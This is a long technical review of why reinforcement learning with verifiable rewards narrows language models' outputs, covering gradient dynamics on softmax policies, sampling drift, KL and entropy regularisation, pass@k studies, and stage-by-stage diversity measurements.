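Suppose options A and B earn a reward of 1 and option C earns 0. The policy starts at probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each logit z starts at the logarithm of its probability. The sum of the three logits stays constant throughout training because their rates of change add up to zero. The difference exp(−z_A) − exp(−z_B) also stays constant, at 2 − 3.33 = −1.33. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that this difference is constant for any two options with equal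 rewards. The paper treats a language model as a mixture of fixed sub-policies, so A and B could also stand for two whole methods.

Together the two constants determine the entire path. Time in the table is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

| Time | Accuracy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Odds of A against B | Pairwise correct-mode diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
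| 0 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1.7 | 0.47 |
| 13 | 95.3% | 0.667 | 0.286 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 59 | 98.9% | 0.777 | 0.212 | 3.7 | 0.34 |
| 361 | 99.8% | 0.883 | 0.115 | 7.7 | 0.20 |
| 2,750 | 99.98% | 0.952 | 0.048 | 20 | 0.09 |

B's probability first rises to 0.308 as both correct answers gain probability from C, and then it starts to fall.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the odds of A over B keep growing, but they leave open whether B's probability falls to zero. In this model it does. C's logit falls without limit, and the three logits have a constant sum, so the sum of A's and B's logits must rise without limit. But exp(−z_B) always exceeds exp(−z_A) by 1.33, which keeps z_B below about −0.29. A's logit must therefore rise without limit, and A's probability approaches 1. D'Aliberti and colleagues state that the same happens whenever one correct solution starts out more likely than the others.

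Sinha and colleagues are right about where this particular process ends but wrong about its speed. At the start, the logarithm of the odds grows by 0.04 per unit of time. At that rate, the odds would have reached about 3 million to 1 by time 361, but they are actually 7.7 to 1. The argument for exponential growth depends on a constant rate, but with equal rewards the rate is proportional to the share of wrong answers, which training drives to zero. Late in the process, the odds grow roughly with the square root of time, so halving B's probability takes about three times as long as all the training up to that point.

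Concentration that slow would be a minor problem, because a policy that stopped at 98.9% accuracy would still give B in about a fifth of its outputs, and eight samples would include B 85% of the time.

GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so it does not follow the plain gradient exactly. The division makes late updates larger without changing their average direction. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, in this model, the average updates of the related methods Dr. GRPO (which omits the division) and MaxRL differ only in size. The same reasoning covers GRPO, so all three methods would take the policy along the same path at different speeds.

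### What can stop the collapse

The outcome depends heavily on the optimisation algorithm. Natural gradient ascent rescales each update according to how much it changes the output probabilities. As Barzdukas and colleagues show, each logit then rises at a rate equal to its reward, so the odds between two equally rewarded outputs never change. A and B would stay at 5 to 3 and end at 0.625 and 0.375, the same probabilities as in the filtered model. The collapse in the table therefore comes from combining the ordinary gradient with softmax logits. Sinha and colleagues state in their abstract that the log odds evolve linearly in the difference between the two rewards. This describes the natural gradient, under which equal rewards cause no collapse, and does not match their own theorem.

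Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model training as a flow of this second kind, so they predict that GRPO preserves the proportions among correct answers, except for random drift. Lochab and colleagues use ordinary gradients and predict that the most likely correct answer steadily gains on the others. Each prediction follows from its update rule, and an optimiser updating the shared parameters of a large network follows neither rule exactly.

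The output that leads at first doesn't always win if rewards differ. Sinha and colleagues say that the outcome with the largest initial product of probability and advantage takes over. Suppose three outputs have probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and rewards of 0.9, 1.0 and 0. The average reward is 0.64, so the products for the first two are 0.156 and 0.036, and the first output pulls further ahead at first. But as the average reward approaches 0.9, the first output's advantage disappears while the second still has one. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under exact gradient ascent only the outputs with the highest reward survive, so the second output eventually wins, although this may take a very long time.

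Regularisation can also prevent the collapse. With a fixed KL penalty, the objective in the three-output example has its optimum at odds of 5 to 3 between A and B. With a fixed entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, A and B are equal at the optimum and C keeps a little probability. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar express the effect of the bonus in their model as

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (φᵢ − φⱼ) − ε log(pᵢ/pⱼ),

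where φ is the score that training gives each output and ε is the weight of the entropy term. The last term pulls the odds back towards even, and it pulls harder the more lopsided they are. Sinha and colleagues say that their theorem holds regardless of KL or entropy terms as long as the objective is still expected return. Adding such a term changes the objective, so the theorem does not apply to the regularised case.

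Their own experiment on a grid seems to contradict this. Two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training but ended with nearly all its samples at the first. A bonus on the entropy of whole paths would be highest if all 42 paths were equally likely, which would give the second end point a sixth of the samples. A policy that almost never reaches the second end point therefore can't be the optimum of that objective. Either the bonus was too weak to steer training in the time available, or in practice it rewarded something other than a spread over whole paths.

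A weak penalty can act too slowly to matter. In the three-output example with a KL penalty of β = 0.001, the push towards A at the table's 98.9% accuracy point is about 20 times as strong as the penalty's pull back towards odds of 5 to 3. At 99.8% the push is still four times as strong, and the pull becomes stronger only at some point beyond that. If training ended before then, the penalty would seem to have done nothing, even though the optimum under the penalty keeps both answers.

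*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further obstacle by deriving the points at which policy-gradient training with a KL penalty stops changing the policy. At such a point, each possible next step has either a probability of zero or a probability set by the base model and the step's chance of leading to success. A step with zero probability is never sampled, so the penalty cannot restore it.

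### What sampling noise adds

The equations so far describe average updates, as if every batch contained each output in exact proportion to its probability. Under those equations, two equally good solutions that start with the same probability remain equally likely, but real batches contain some outputs more often than their probabilities imply and others less often. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with GRPO, starting from equal probabilities on all outputs, and it collapsed onto a single correct output. Which correct output it settled on was arbitrary. Chance differences in sampling put one ahead, and the feedback loop could then amplify that lead.

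Sampling noise can reduce diversity even without a feedback loop. Wang and colleagues consider a policy that is already always correct, trained with a reward of 1 for each correct output and no baseline. Suppose it gives two correct answers with equal probability and the trainer draws one sample per update. After one update with a step size of 1, the sampled answer's probability rises to 73% and the other's falls to 27%. Each answer is equally likely to be sampled, so the expected change in each logit is zero. But whichever is sampled, the policy becomes less even, and the probability that two outputs differ drops from 0.50 to 0.39.

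The next update shows why the average does not change. The leading answer is now more likely to come up, but each time it does, the logarithm of the odds moves by only 0.54. The trailing answer comes up less often but moves it back by 1.46, so the two effects cancel exactly. Wang and colleagues prove that under these conditions the expected distance from an even split never decreases from one update to the next.

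They also tested this on a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that had to find routes through a random network of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the model reached and kept 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of distinct correct routes in 100 samples kept falling until it gave only one route for each pair of nodes. Once accuracy reached 100%, the feedback loop had no errors left to act on, which suggests that noise caused the rest of the decline.

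GRPO behaves differently at this stage because a group whose outputs are all correct produces no update. Noise can therefore reduce diversity only while some groups still contain a mistake. The size of the reduction depends on the learning rate and the group size.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar compare the process under GRPO to genetic drift, in which one of several equally fit gene variants takes over a population by chance. In the standard theory of drift, a variant's probability of taking over equals its initial share, and the takeover is slower in larger populations. The number of samples per update corresponds to the population size. If drift were the only force in the three-output example, training would settle on B in 37.5% of runs, because B starts with that share of the correct outputs. If amplification dominated, training would settle on A almost every time.

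### Telling the explanations apart

A policy may lose most of its solutions because the objective's optimum excludes them, the updates amplify one solution's early lead, chance removes them, the direction of the KL divergence favours few modes, or the network cannot represent them all. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same run, but they lead to different predictions.

The optimum depends only on the rewards, the base model and β, so runs that reach it should all end with the same mixture of solutions, even if they use different random seeds, group sizes or starting policies. This mixture can be calculated and compared with the measured one. For the usual KL penalty and equal rewards, the calculation needs only the base model's split between correct answers. However, the rewards have to be equal in practice. If one method succeeds in 95% of attempts and another in 90%,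 and training can shift the policy between methods more easily than it can fix the mistakes in either, then dropping the second method raises the average reward. The loss of diversity might look arbitrary, but it would be a preference for the more reliable method, so an experimenter should measure each method's success rate before attributing the loss to the updates.

Repeating a run with many seeds would help distinguish amplification from drift. The initially rarer solution should win about as often as its starting share under drift, but hardly ever under amplification. Larger groups should also slow drift roughly in proportion to their size, while doing little to slow the amplification of an existing lead. The experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues with the answers 1 and 2 comes close to the many-seed test. Most runs settled on the answer the base model favours, but both explanations predict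 this. Choosing between them would require comparing the exact share of runs that settled on that answer with the base model's probability of giving it.

d'Aliberti and colleagues ran a version of the second test, increasing the group size from 16 to 24 on their ModeBench tasks. Pairwise diversity went from 0.004 to 0.008, with no clear change on any task. This says little about drift, because slowing a process by half makes no visible difference once it has finished. Measuring how fast diversity falls early in training would be more informative.

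In the three-output example, exact gradient ascent would need a time of about 1.7 million to reduce diversity to 0.004, roughly 30,000 times as long as it takes to reach 98.9% accuracy. Language models may start with a much more lopsided split, and their training differs from the example in many ways. Still, slow amplification of a modest lead seems unlikely to produce such a complete collapse unless noise, large update steps or shared parameters also contribute.

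Reverse KL is the weakest of the explanations, because the direction of the KL divergence matters only when a policy cannot represent its target. The softmax policies in this section have a separate logit for each output, so they can match any target that gives every output a nonzero probability, but they still collapsed. The reverse KL explanation therefore depends on the one about limited model families.

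One direct test of whether limited capacity causes the collapse is to train the same network by imitation on a varied set of correct answers and see whether it can be both accurate and diverse. d'Aliberti and colleagues came close to this with a method that stores one correct example of each solution found during training and keeps training on all of them equally. Averaged over their five tasks, the method raised pairwise diversity from 0.004 to 0.376 and pass@8 from 0.444 to 0.748. The network could evidently represent several solutions per problem and be more accurate, so limited capacity can't explain the collapse on these tasks, though it may still stop the network from matching the filtered model exactly.

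The same experiments give some support to the idea that solutions disappear because the policy stops sampling them. A version that stored only the first correct solution found for each problem, and so could not balance several, still reached a diversity of 0.218. But replaying stored answers also changes the objective, so these results can't show how much of the original loss came from amplification and how much from chance. A cleaner test would start from a network already trained to imitate the filtered model, switch to ordinary GRPO, and vary only the group size and the seed. If the network stayed diverse, the original loss would be due to the path training took from the base model. If nearly every run collapsed onto the solution that started slightly ahead, the cause would be amplification. If different solutions won in different runs, in proportion to their starting shares, the cause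 would be random drift.

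## How much do language models narrow under reinforcement learning?

A language model can narrow in two ways during reinforcement learning. It may solve fewer problems given many attempts at each, or solve the same problems with fewer distinct solutions. Most of the published debate is about the first, which researchers measure by pass@k at large k.

### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the models they came from, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For maths, they tested Llama and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions trained by RLVR, on six benchmarks ranging from grade-school problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They made similar comparisons for programming and for maths questions with images.

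The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In one block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model missed.

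Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. As further evidence, they measured how probable the trained model's answers to two AIME problems were under the base model. The probability was typically high, although two problems is a very small sample.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed it on 821 held-out competition problems.

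| GRPO updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the drop in pass@256 came late in training. The first 150 updates raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points, or about 7 problems. The next 300 updates raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems.

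Yue and colleagues also trained the same model with five other algorithms. With GRPO scored at update 150, three of the six algorithms matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems. All six exceeded it on the easier MATH500 benchmark, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Their results show that RLVR can reduce coverage and that longer training made the loss worse in this run, but they don't support the claim that RLVR always reduces coverage.

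### Overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that training length is central to diversity collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the problems), drawing eight outputs per problem in each epoch. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

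Stopping at epoch 5 would have prevented only about half of the loss in pass@256. The base model averaged about 26% for pass@1 and 79.7% for pass@256 on these benchmarks. The first five epochs lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points but raised pass@1 by nearly 11, whereas the next fifteen lowered pass@256 by a similar amount and barely raised pass@1.

Chen and colleagues use "overtraining" to mean continuing to train on a problem after its contribution to some measure has stopped growing. If one of eight sampled outputs is correct, the simplest estimate of the success rate is 1/8. At that rate, pass@256 is already within about 10^-15 of 1. More training on the problem can raise pass@1 by making the model more reliable, but it can hardly raise pass@256. It can still concentrate probability on whichever correct solutions the model already favours.

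They overstate slightly in saying that any problem with an observed success is already saturated. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% has a pass@256 of only 40%, but 1.6% of groups of eight samples will contain a success. Their Bayesian calculation accounts for such lucky successes and supports a weaker claim. With the nine possible success counts weighted equally, it assigns 97% of the remaining value for pass@256 to problems with no observed success.

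Chen and colleagues tested the idea by training only on problems for which all eight outputs were wrong. Standard GRPO learns nothing from such a group, so they used a loss that gives wrong answers a negative reward even when the group has no correct ones. Training then only makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other outputs. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more observed successes tended to lower pass@256.

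They also tracked individual problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 256 outputs was correct. The base model had failed on 265 held-out problems. The trained model solved 70 of these after 2 epochs, but only 38 after 20 epochs. The model trained for 20 epochs also failed on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

Some of these changes are noise, because a model that rarely solves a problem can produce a correct answer in one set of 256 samples and none in the next. But if no success rates had changed, gains and losses should be about equally common, so the excess of losses is real. In 32 of the lost problems, the base model had given at least five correct answers, so chance is unlikely to explain most of those losses.

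The gains are less certain. Only 3 of the 38 problems gained had five or more correct outputs, and 21 had just one. A problem with a constant success rate of 1% has about a 0.9% chance of producing no correct output in one set and at least five in the next, so 200 such problems would yield about two apparent gains of this size. The experiment on problems with no observed success is better evidence that reinforcement learning can extend coverage, because it raised the total number of problems solved.

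Chen and colleagues used this analysis to build a training method that skips any problem with four or more correct outputs out of eight and gives the most weight to problems with none. Its pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks, but its pass@1 was 0.9 to 2.5 points below that of the best competing method. Each result comes from a single run of one 7-billion-parameter model.

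### Where coverage grew

In most of this work, the model writes one answer, which is marked right or wrong. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at the software company Databricks trained a search agent, a model that repeatedly queries a collection of documents before answering. One version learned to write reports on biomedical questions, and each report was scored by how many of the expected facts it contained. The researchers measured max@k, the best score among k attempts, which extends pass@k to answers that can be partly right.

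*KARL* reports that max@k, the best score among k attempts, rose in each of three rounds of training at every k tested, up to 16. The trained agent's average score with one attempt matched the base model's best of 8, and its best of 2 exceeded the base model's best of 16. *KARL* interprets this as evidence that training taught the agent new abilities, because training that only made existing solutions more frequent should leave scores at large k unchanged.

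A limit of 16 attempts is too low to be conclusive, since the base models in the experiments by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. But base models can catch up within that limit. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, ordinary GRPO was already behind the base model at 8 attempts on a 500-problem maths benchmark and at 16 on AIME 2025.

A second version of the agent learned to identify a person or thing from several clues scattered across web documents. Of the training questions that the base model had never answered correctly in 16 attempts, the trained agent answered 37.2% correctly at least once but not every time. No question went from always solved to never solved. Chance could account for a good part of the 37.2%, because an agent with a fixed 5% chance of answering a question correctly will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

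On the same task, the base model often used all 200 steps it was allowed without reaching an answer. After one round of training on both tasks, the agent's median search fell from 50 steps to 20, and its searches no longer clustered at the limit. A model that keeps running out of steps can fail all its attempts for that reason. Learning to finish is a useful new ability that would therefore raise scores at every k, even if the model found no new ways to reason.

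Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the lack of signal from unsolved problems by adding solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 outputs per training problem from the student model to find the problems it rarely or never solved. The teacher then wrote detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The student imitated the solutions, then trained with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to match its current ability.

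They applied this curriculum and plain RLVR to five models. Averaging their results over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 gives these changes in pass@256 relative to each starting model:

| Starting model | Plain RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 points | +8.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.1 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −15.0 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
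| Mean | −0.5 | +9.8 |

The curriculum improved on every starting model. Plain RLVR had a mean effect close to zero, but it produced a large gain in coverage for Qwen3 and an equally large loss for Llama. Testing only one of these models would therefore have given a misleading picture of how RLVR affects coverage.

Part of Qwen3-8B's gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected format. Before training, it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt and a surprisingly low 23% in 256 attempts. Chen and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in any boxed expression in the output raised their own base model's scores on all benchmarks. They interpreted the early gains from RLVR partly as better instruction following. If a starting model's correct answers often fail the checker because of their format, training can raise measured coverage without changing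 the model's mathematical ability.

Cai and colleagues also report that the curriculum solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed. These counts are less reliable than the percentages. For example, the paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the model's benchmark scores imply 53. More importantly, the researchers compared the curriculum only with the starting model and plain RLVR. They didn't include a model trained only to imitate the teacher's solutions, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

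### Fewer solutions to each problem

The ModeBench experiments by d'Aliberti and colleagues directly measure the loss of alternative solutions to the same problem, a loss that pass@k can't detect. The benchmark's five tasks are colouring a graph, combining numbers into an arithmetic expression, writing Python functions, solving algebra problems and planning under constraints. Each difficulty level of a task has 384 training problems and 128 held-out ones.

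They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the easiest level of each task with three algorithms, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, which gives 15 comparisons. Averaged over random seeds, pairwise correct-mode diversity, the chance that two correct outputs are different solutions, fell in 14 of them. The largest change was on the Python task, where the model solved 73 of the 128 held-out problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

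d'Aliberti and colleagues then tested seven leading models available through online services, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the three easier levels, these models were correct 99.1% of the time, but their mean pairwise diversity was only 0.232, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common solutions. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters reached 0.570, or about 2.3 solutions, though it answered only 27% of its prompts correctly. All seven leading models became more concentrated from the easiest level to the third, even though they stayed almost perfectly accurate.

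GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight answers to each of 128 graph-colouring problems at the third level. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. In several tasks, the number of solutions found levelled off far below the number known to exist, even with 512 attempts per problem. The Python problems had several hundred possible solutions on average, but 512 attempts produced only one to four of them. A model choosing uniformly at random among 300 solutions would find about 246 of them in 512 attempts.

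These figures show how concentrated the leading models' outputs are, but they can't show that reinforcement learning caused it, because only the companies can test the same models before that training. Competent programmers would also repeat themselves to some extent. If asked for a divisor of each number, most people would write a loop that returns the smallest one, and they would do the same if asked again. The before-and-after comparison on Qwen2.5-3B is stronger evidence about reinforcement learning, although it covers only one small model trained on narrow tasks.

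The preferred answer also differs between models. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that mixing outputs from two independent models covered more solutions than either model alone. So at least some of the concentration comes from each model's own history rather than from one solution being clearly better than the rest.

### Separating reinforcement learning from earlier training

Most chatbots go through other kinds of training between the base model and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. If researchers compare only the base model with the finished chatbot, they may blame reinforcement learning for a loss of diversity that happened earlier.

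The developers of the Olmo 3 models released the intermediate versions and the training data, so researchers can examine each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these models, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included maths, programming, summaries and stories. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt and measured the average embedding distance between them, excluding any reasoning before the final answer.

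Three training routes start from the same base model. "Think" trains the model to reason at length before answering, "Instruct" trains it to answer directly, and "RL-Zero" skips the supervised and preference stages. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
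| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On the two longer routes, reinforcement learning accounts for very little of the average loss of diversity across 15 tasks, but its effect on individual tasks can be large. On a set of grade-school maths problems, the reinforcement-learning stage of the Instruct route removed 37% of the base model's diversity. In tasks of this kind, a program can check the answer and one method tends to dominate.

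The supervised stage narrowed the Think models more than any other stage, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. The 2.3 million examples for Think came from only two teacher models. The Instruct route started from the Think model after its supervised stage, when it had 38% of the base model's diversity. Training on 2.2 million examples from more varied sources raised this to 62%, so supervised fine-tuning can increase diversity as well as reduce it. The number of teachers is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two datasets also differed in other ways, such as whether the examples included reasoning.

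*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found a similar early loss in coverage. In models trained on reasoning tasks, pass@k fell rapidly during supervised fine-tuning while pass@1 improved, and later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. An experiment that starts from a fine-tuned model may therefore find little loss of diversity during reinforcement learning because fine-tuning had already removed most of it.

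The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models had changed rather little. They solved between 50% and 61% of the grade-school problems with one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Training that has added almost no accuracy has had little opportunity to narrow a policy's outputs. The figure doesn't show how much diversity RL-Zero would keep if training continued until it matched Think.

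Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out reasoning causes the uniformity by making the Think models answer directly. Accuracy fell by 18 points on the grade-school problems and 32 points on geometry, but diversity hardly changed on most tasks. The models had learned a narrow range of final answers during training.

Some of the lost diversity is desirable, because wrong answers add variety too. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance between all outputs and then between correct outputs only. If the first falls by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, then 60% of the loss is a narrowing among correct answers, and the rest comes from removing mistakes. They did this for six tasks with checkable answers:

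| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Maths (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | below 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety consisted of wrong programs, whereas in maths more than half of it came from correct answers becoming more alike. These proportions are approximate, because embedding distance is sensitive to wording and the measure of variety among correct outputs leaves out problems with fewer than two of them.

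Karouzos and colleagues argue that variety among correct outputs determines how much a model gains from majority voting, which selects the most frequent final answer among several outputs. Of two models that were each right about 49% of the time in algebra, the one with twice the diversity gained 15 points from voting and the other gained 7. But the explanation can't be quite right for problems with a single correct result, because all correct outputs count towards that result, whatever method they use. The outcome of the vote depends on how often the model is right on each problem and how widely its wrong answers scatter.

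### Conditions that decide the outcome

The starting success rate determines how often GRPO gets a group with both correct and wrong outputs, the only kind it learns from. With eight outputs per group, a problem that the model solves half the time produces such a group in 99% of cases. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* calculates how often harder problems produce no correct output at all:

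| Success rate | Groups of eight with no correct output | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.0% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 66.3% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 40% |

A problem with a success rate of 1% therefore counts as solved in most large-k tests, yet training seldom produces a correct answer to reinforce. If the success rate stayed constant, 20 epochs with eight outputs each would produce at least one correct answer with a probability of 80%. But updates on easier problems change the parameters that all problems share, which can lower the success rate further.

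If this account is right, losses should concentrate on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* tested this on 3,000 problems and found the predicted pattern across three random seeds. A modified version of GRPO that penalised departures from the base model only on problems where the base model failed all eight attempts improved both pass@1 and large-k coverage over ordinary GRPO. When Yue and colleagues instead applied a KL penalty with a beta of 0.001 to all problems, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. The choice of problems may explain the difference, but the selective penalty was also a thousand times as strong, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of that choice.

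Most tests use problems that never appeared in training, so any losses on them must come from what the model generalises from other problems. In the 450-update run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points on held-out problems and by 2.9 points on training problems. The smaller drop on training problems would be expected if occasional direct reinforcement protects some rare solutions.

How much of the loss is visible depends on the difficulty of the benchmark. On the 500-problem maths benchmark used by Chen and colleagues, the base model solved 96.2% of problems in 256 attempts, and the basic policy-gradient method lowered this by 4.2 points. On a set of olympiad problems, where the base model solved 78.5%, the same method lowered it by 9.8 points. On much harder problems, the loss may appear only beyond 256 attempts, because the base model needs more attempts before its advantage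 appears.

Choosing when to stop training is a more direct way to trade reliability against coverage. Chen and colleagues compared stopping points for a method that gives less weight to correct answers than to mistakes. On the olympiad problems, pass@1 rose from 36.3% after 5 epochs to 38.5% after 20, while pass@256 fell from 77.4% to 73.7%. The longer run is therefore better for someone who will use a single answer, but the shorter run is better if hundreds of candidates can be checked automatically.

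New information can change the outcome more fundamentally. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, and if every attempt fails, the model gets no example of a correct solution, which a teacher can provide. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model stayed well above its base model at every k they tested, whereas their RLVR models did not. They suggest that repeated interaction with an environment could also give a model experience it would not generate alone.

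Search agents fit that suggestion, since a retrieved document can contain a fact that the model would never have guessed. But *KARL* differs from the maths experiments in its task, algorithm, training data, scoring and access to documents. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same questions with the same algorithm, giving one copy feedback during each attempt and the other only a final verdict. It would then compare both with the base model at several hundred attempts. The base model would need the same tools, because otherwise access to documents could account for the gain.

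## Does a more random policy find more different solutions?

If a policy keeps returning the same solution, practitioners can make it more random by raising the sampling temperature after training. During training, they can reward entropy, penalise distance from the base model, or limit the updates that concentrate probability. All these methods act on the probabilities of tokens or whole texts, so the extra randomness may produce new solutions, new wordings or new mistakes.

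### What each control does to the probabilities

A language model computes a logit for each possible next token. Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. If a model begins with one method 95% of the time and another 5%, the odds are 19 to 1. At T = 1.5 they fall to about 7 to 1, and the rarer method's share rises to 12%.

Temperature also affects every later token, including those where only one continuation is right. Suppose the answer needs 200 more tokens, and at T = 1 each has a 0.1% chance of being replaced by a single wrong alternative that ruins the answer. Then 82% of answers avoid an error. At T = 1.5, the chance of an error rises to about 1% per token, and only 14% of answers avoid one. The rarer method then leads to a correct answer in 1.7% of samples, down from 4.1%, so the higher temperature makes the second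 solution harder to find.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus to the reward, weighted by a coefficient α. For a single answer, perfect training would give each text a probability proportional to exp(R(y)/α), where R(y) is its reward. All correct texts would be equally likely, even if the base model strongly preferred some. But the solutions would not be equally likely, because some can be worded in more ways than others. If one solution has 1,000 possible wordings and another has 10, the first would make up 99% of the correct outputs.

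An entropy bonus also favours wrong texts, because they vastly outnumber correct ones. If there are 10^20 wrong texts for each correct one, α must be below about 0.022 for the optimal policy to be right at least half the time. A KL penalty avoids this problem by using the base model's probabilities instead of treating all texts as equally likely, so meaningless texts get almost no probability. But it also keeps the base model's preferences among equally good solutions.

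Other methods change the updates instead of the objective. Many implementations take several steps on one batch of samples and use clipping, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%. On one batch, a useful token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise to only about 0.012, while one at 0.8 can reach 0.96. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested different limits on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept entropy from collapsing and even increased it. Loosening the lower limit by the same amount, which lets unlikely tokens become even less likely, made the collapse worse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern.

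Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced a more selective method, Clip-Cov, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. It blocks updates on the tiny fraction of tokens that most strongly combine high probability with high advantage, because reinforcing tokens that are already likely reduces entropy fastest. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run for a language-model agent that used Clip-Cov with a ratio of 0.0002, or 0.02% of tokens. Entropy declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 instead of collapsing.

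### How rewording raises entropy

The entropy of a policy's texts equals the entropy of its choice of solution plus the average entropy of the wording given that solution. A training log that reports only average token entropy does not separate the two.

Suppose all of a policy's answers are correct, and each answer involves 11 choices: one between two methods and ten between pairs of synonyms.

| Split between methods | Split between synonyms | Average entropy per choice | Chance that eight samples include both methods |
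|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 90/10 | 0.31 | 34% |
| 95/5 | 50/50 | 0.65 | 34% |
| 50/50 | 90/10 | 0.36 | 99% |

The second policy uses the synonyms equally often, which doubles the entropy but doesn't make the second method easier to find. The third policy has only 14% more entropy than the first, but because it uses the methods equally often, eight samples will almost certainly include both. A researcher who chose the policy with the highest entropy would pick the second, although the third is far better at finding both methods.

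Entropy can also remain steady while a model's outputs stop depending on its prompts. *RAGEN-2*, a study of language-model agents, found that some policies with stable entropy had come to use the same templates whatever the input. For example, an agent might choose with equal probability among the same eight plans for every task. Its entropy on each task would be log 8, the same as for an agent that chose with equal probability among eight plans suited to that task.

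### A hedge against an unknown reward

A random policy can be optimal even when variety has no value in itself. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) consider a policy that must match a hidden target and keeps trying until it does. If it produces the target with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so it needs infinitely many for a target it never produces. To minimise the average number of attempts, the policy should give each candidate a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being the target. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning finds this policy if the reward is half the logarithm of that chance.

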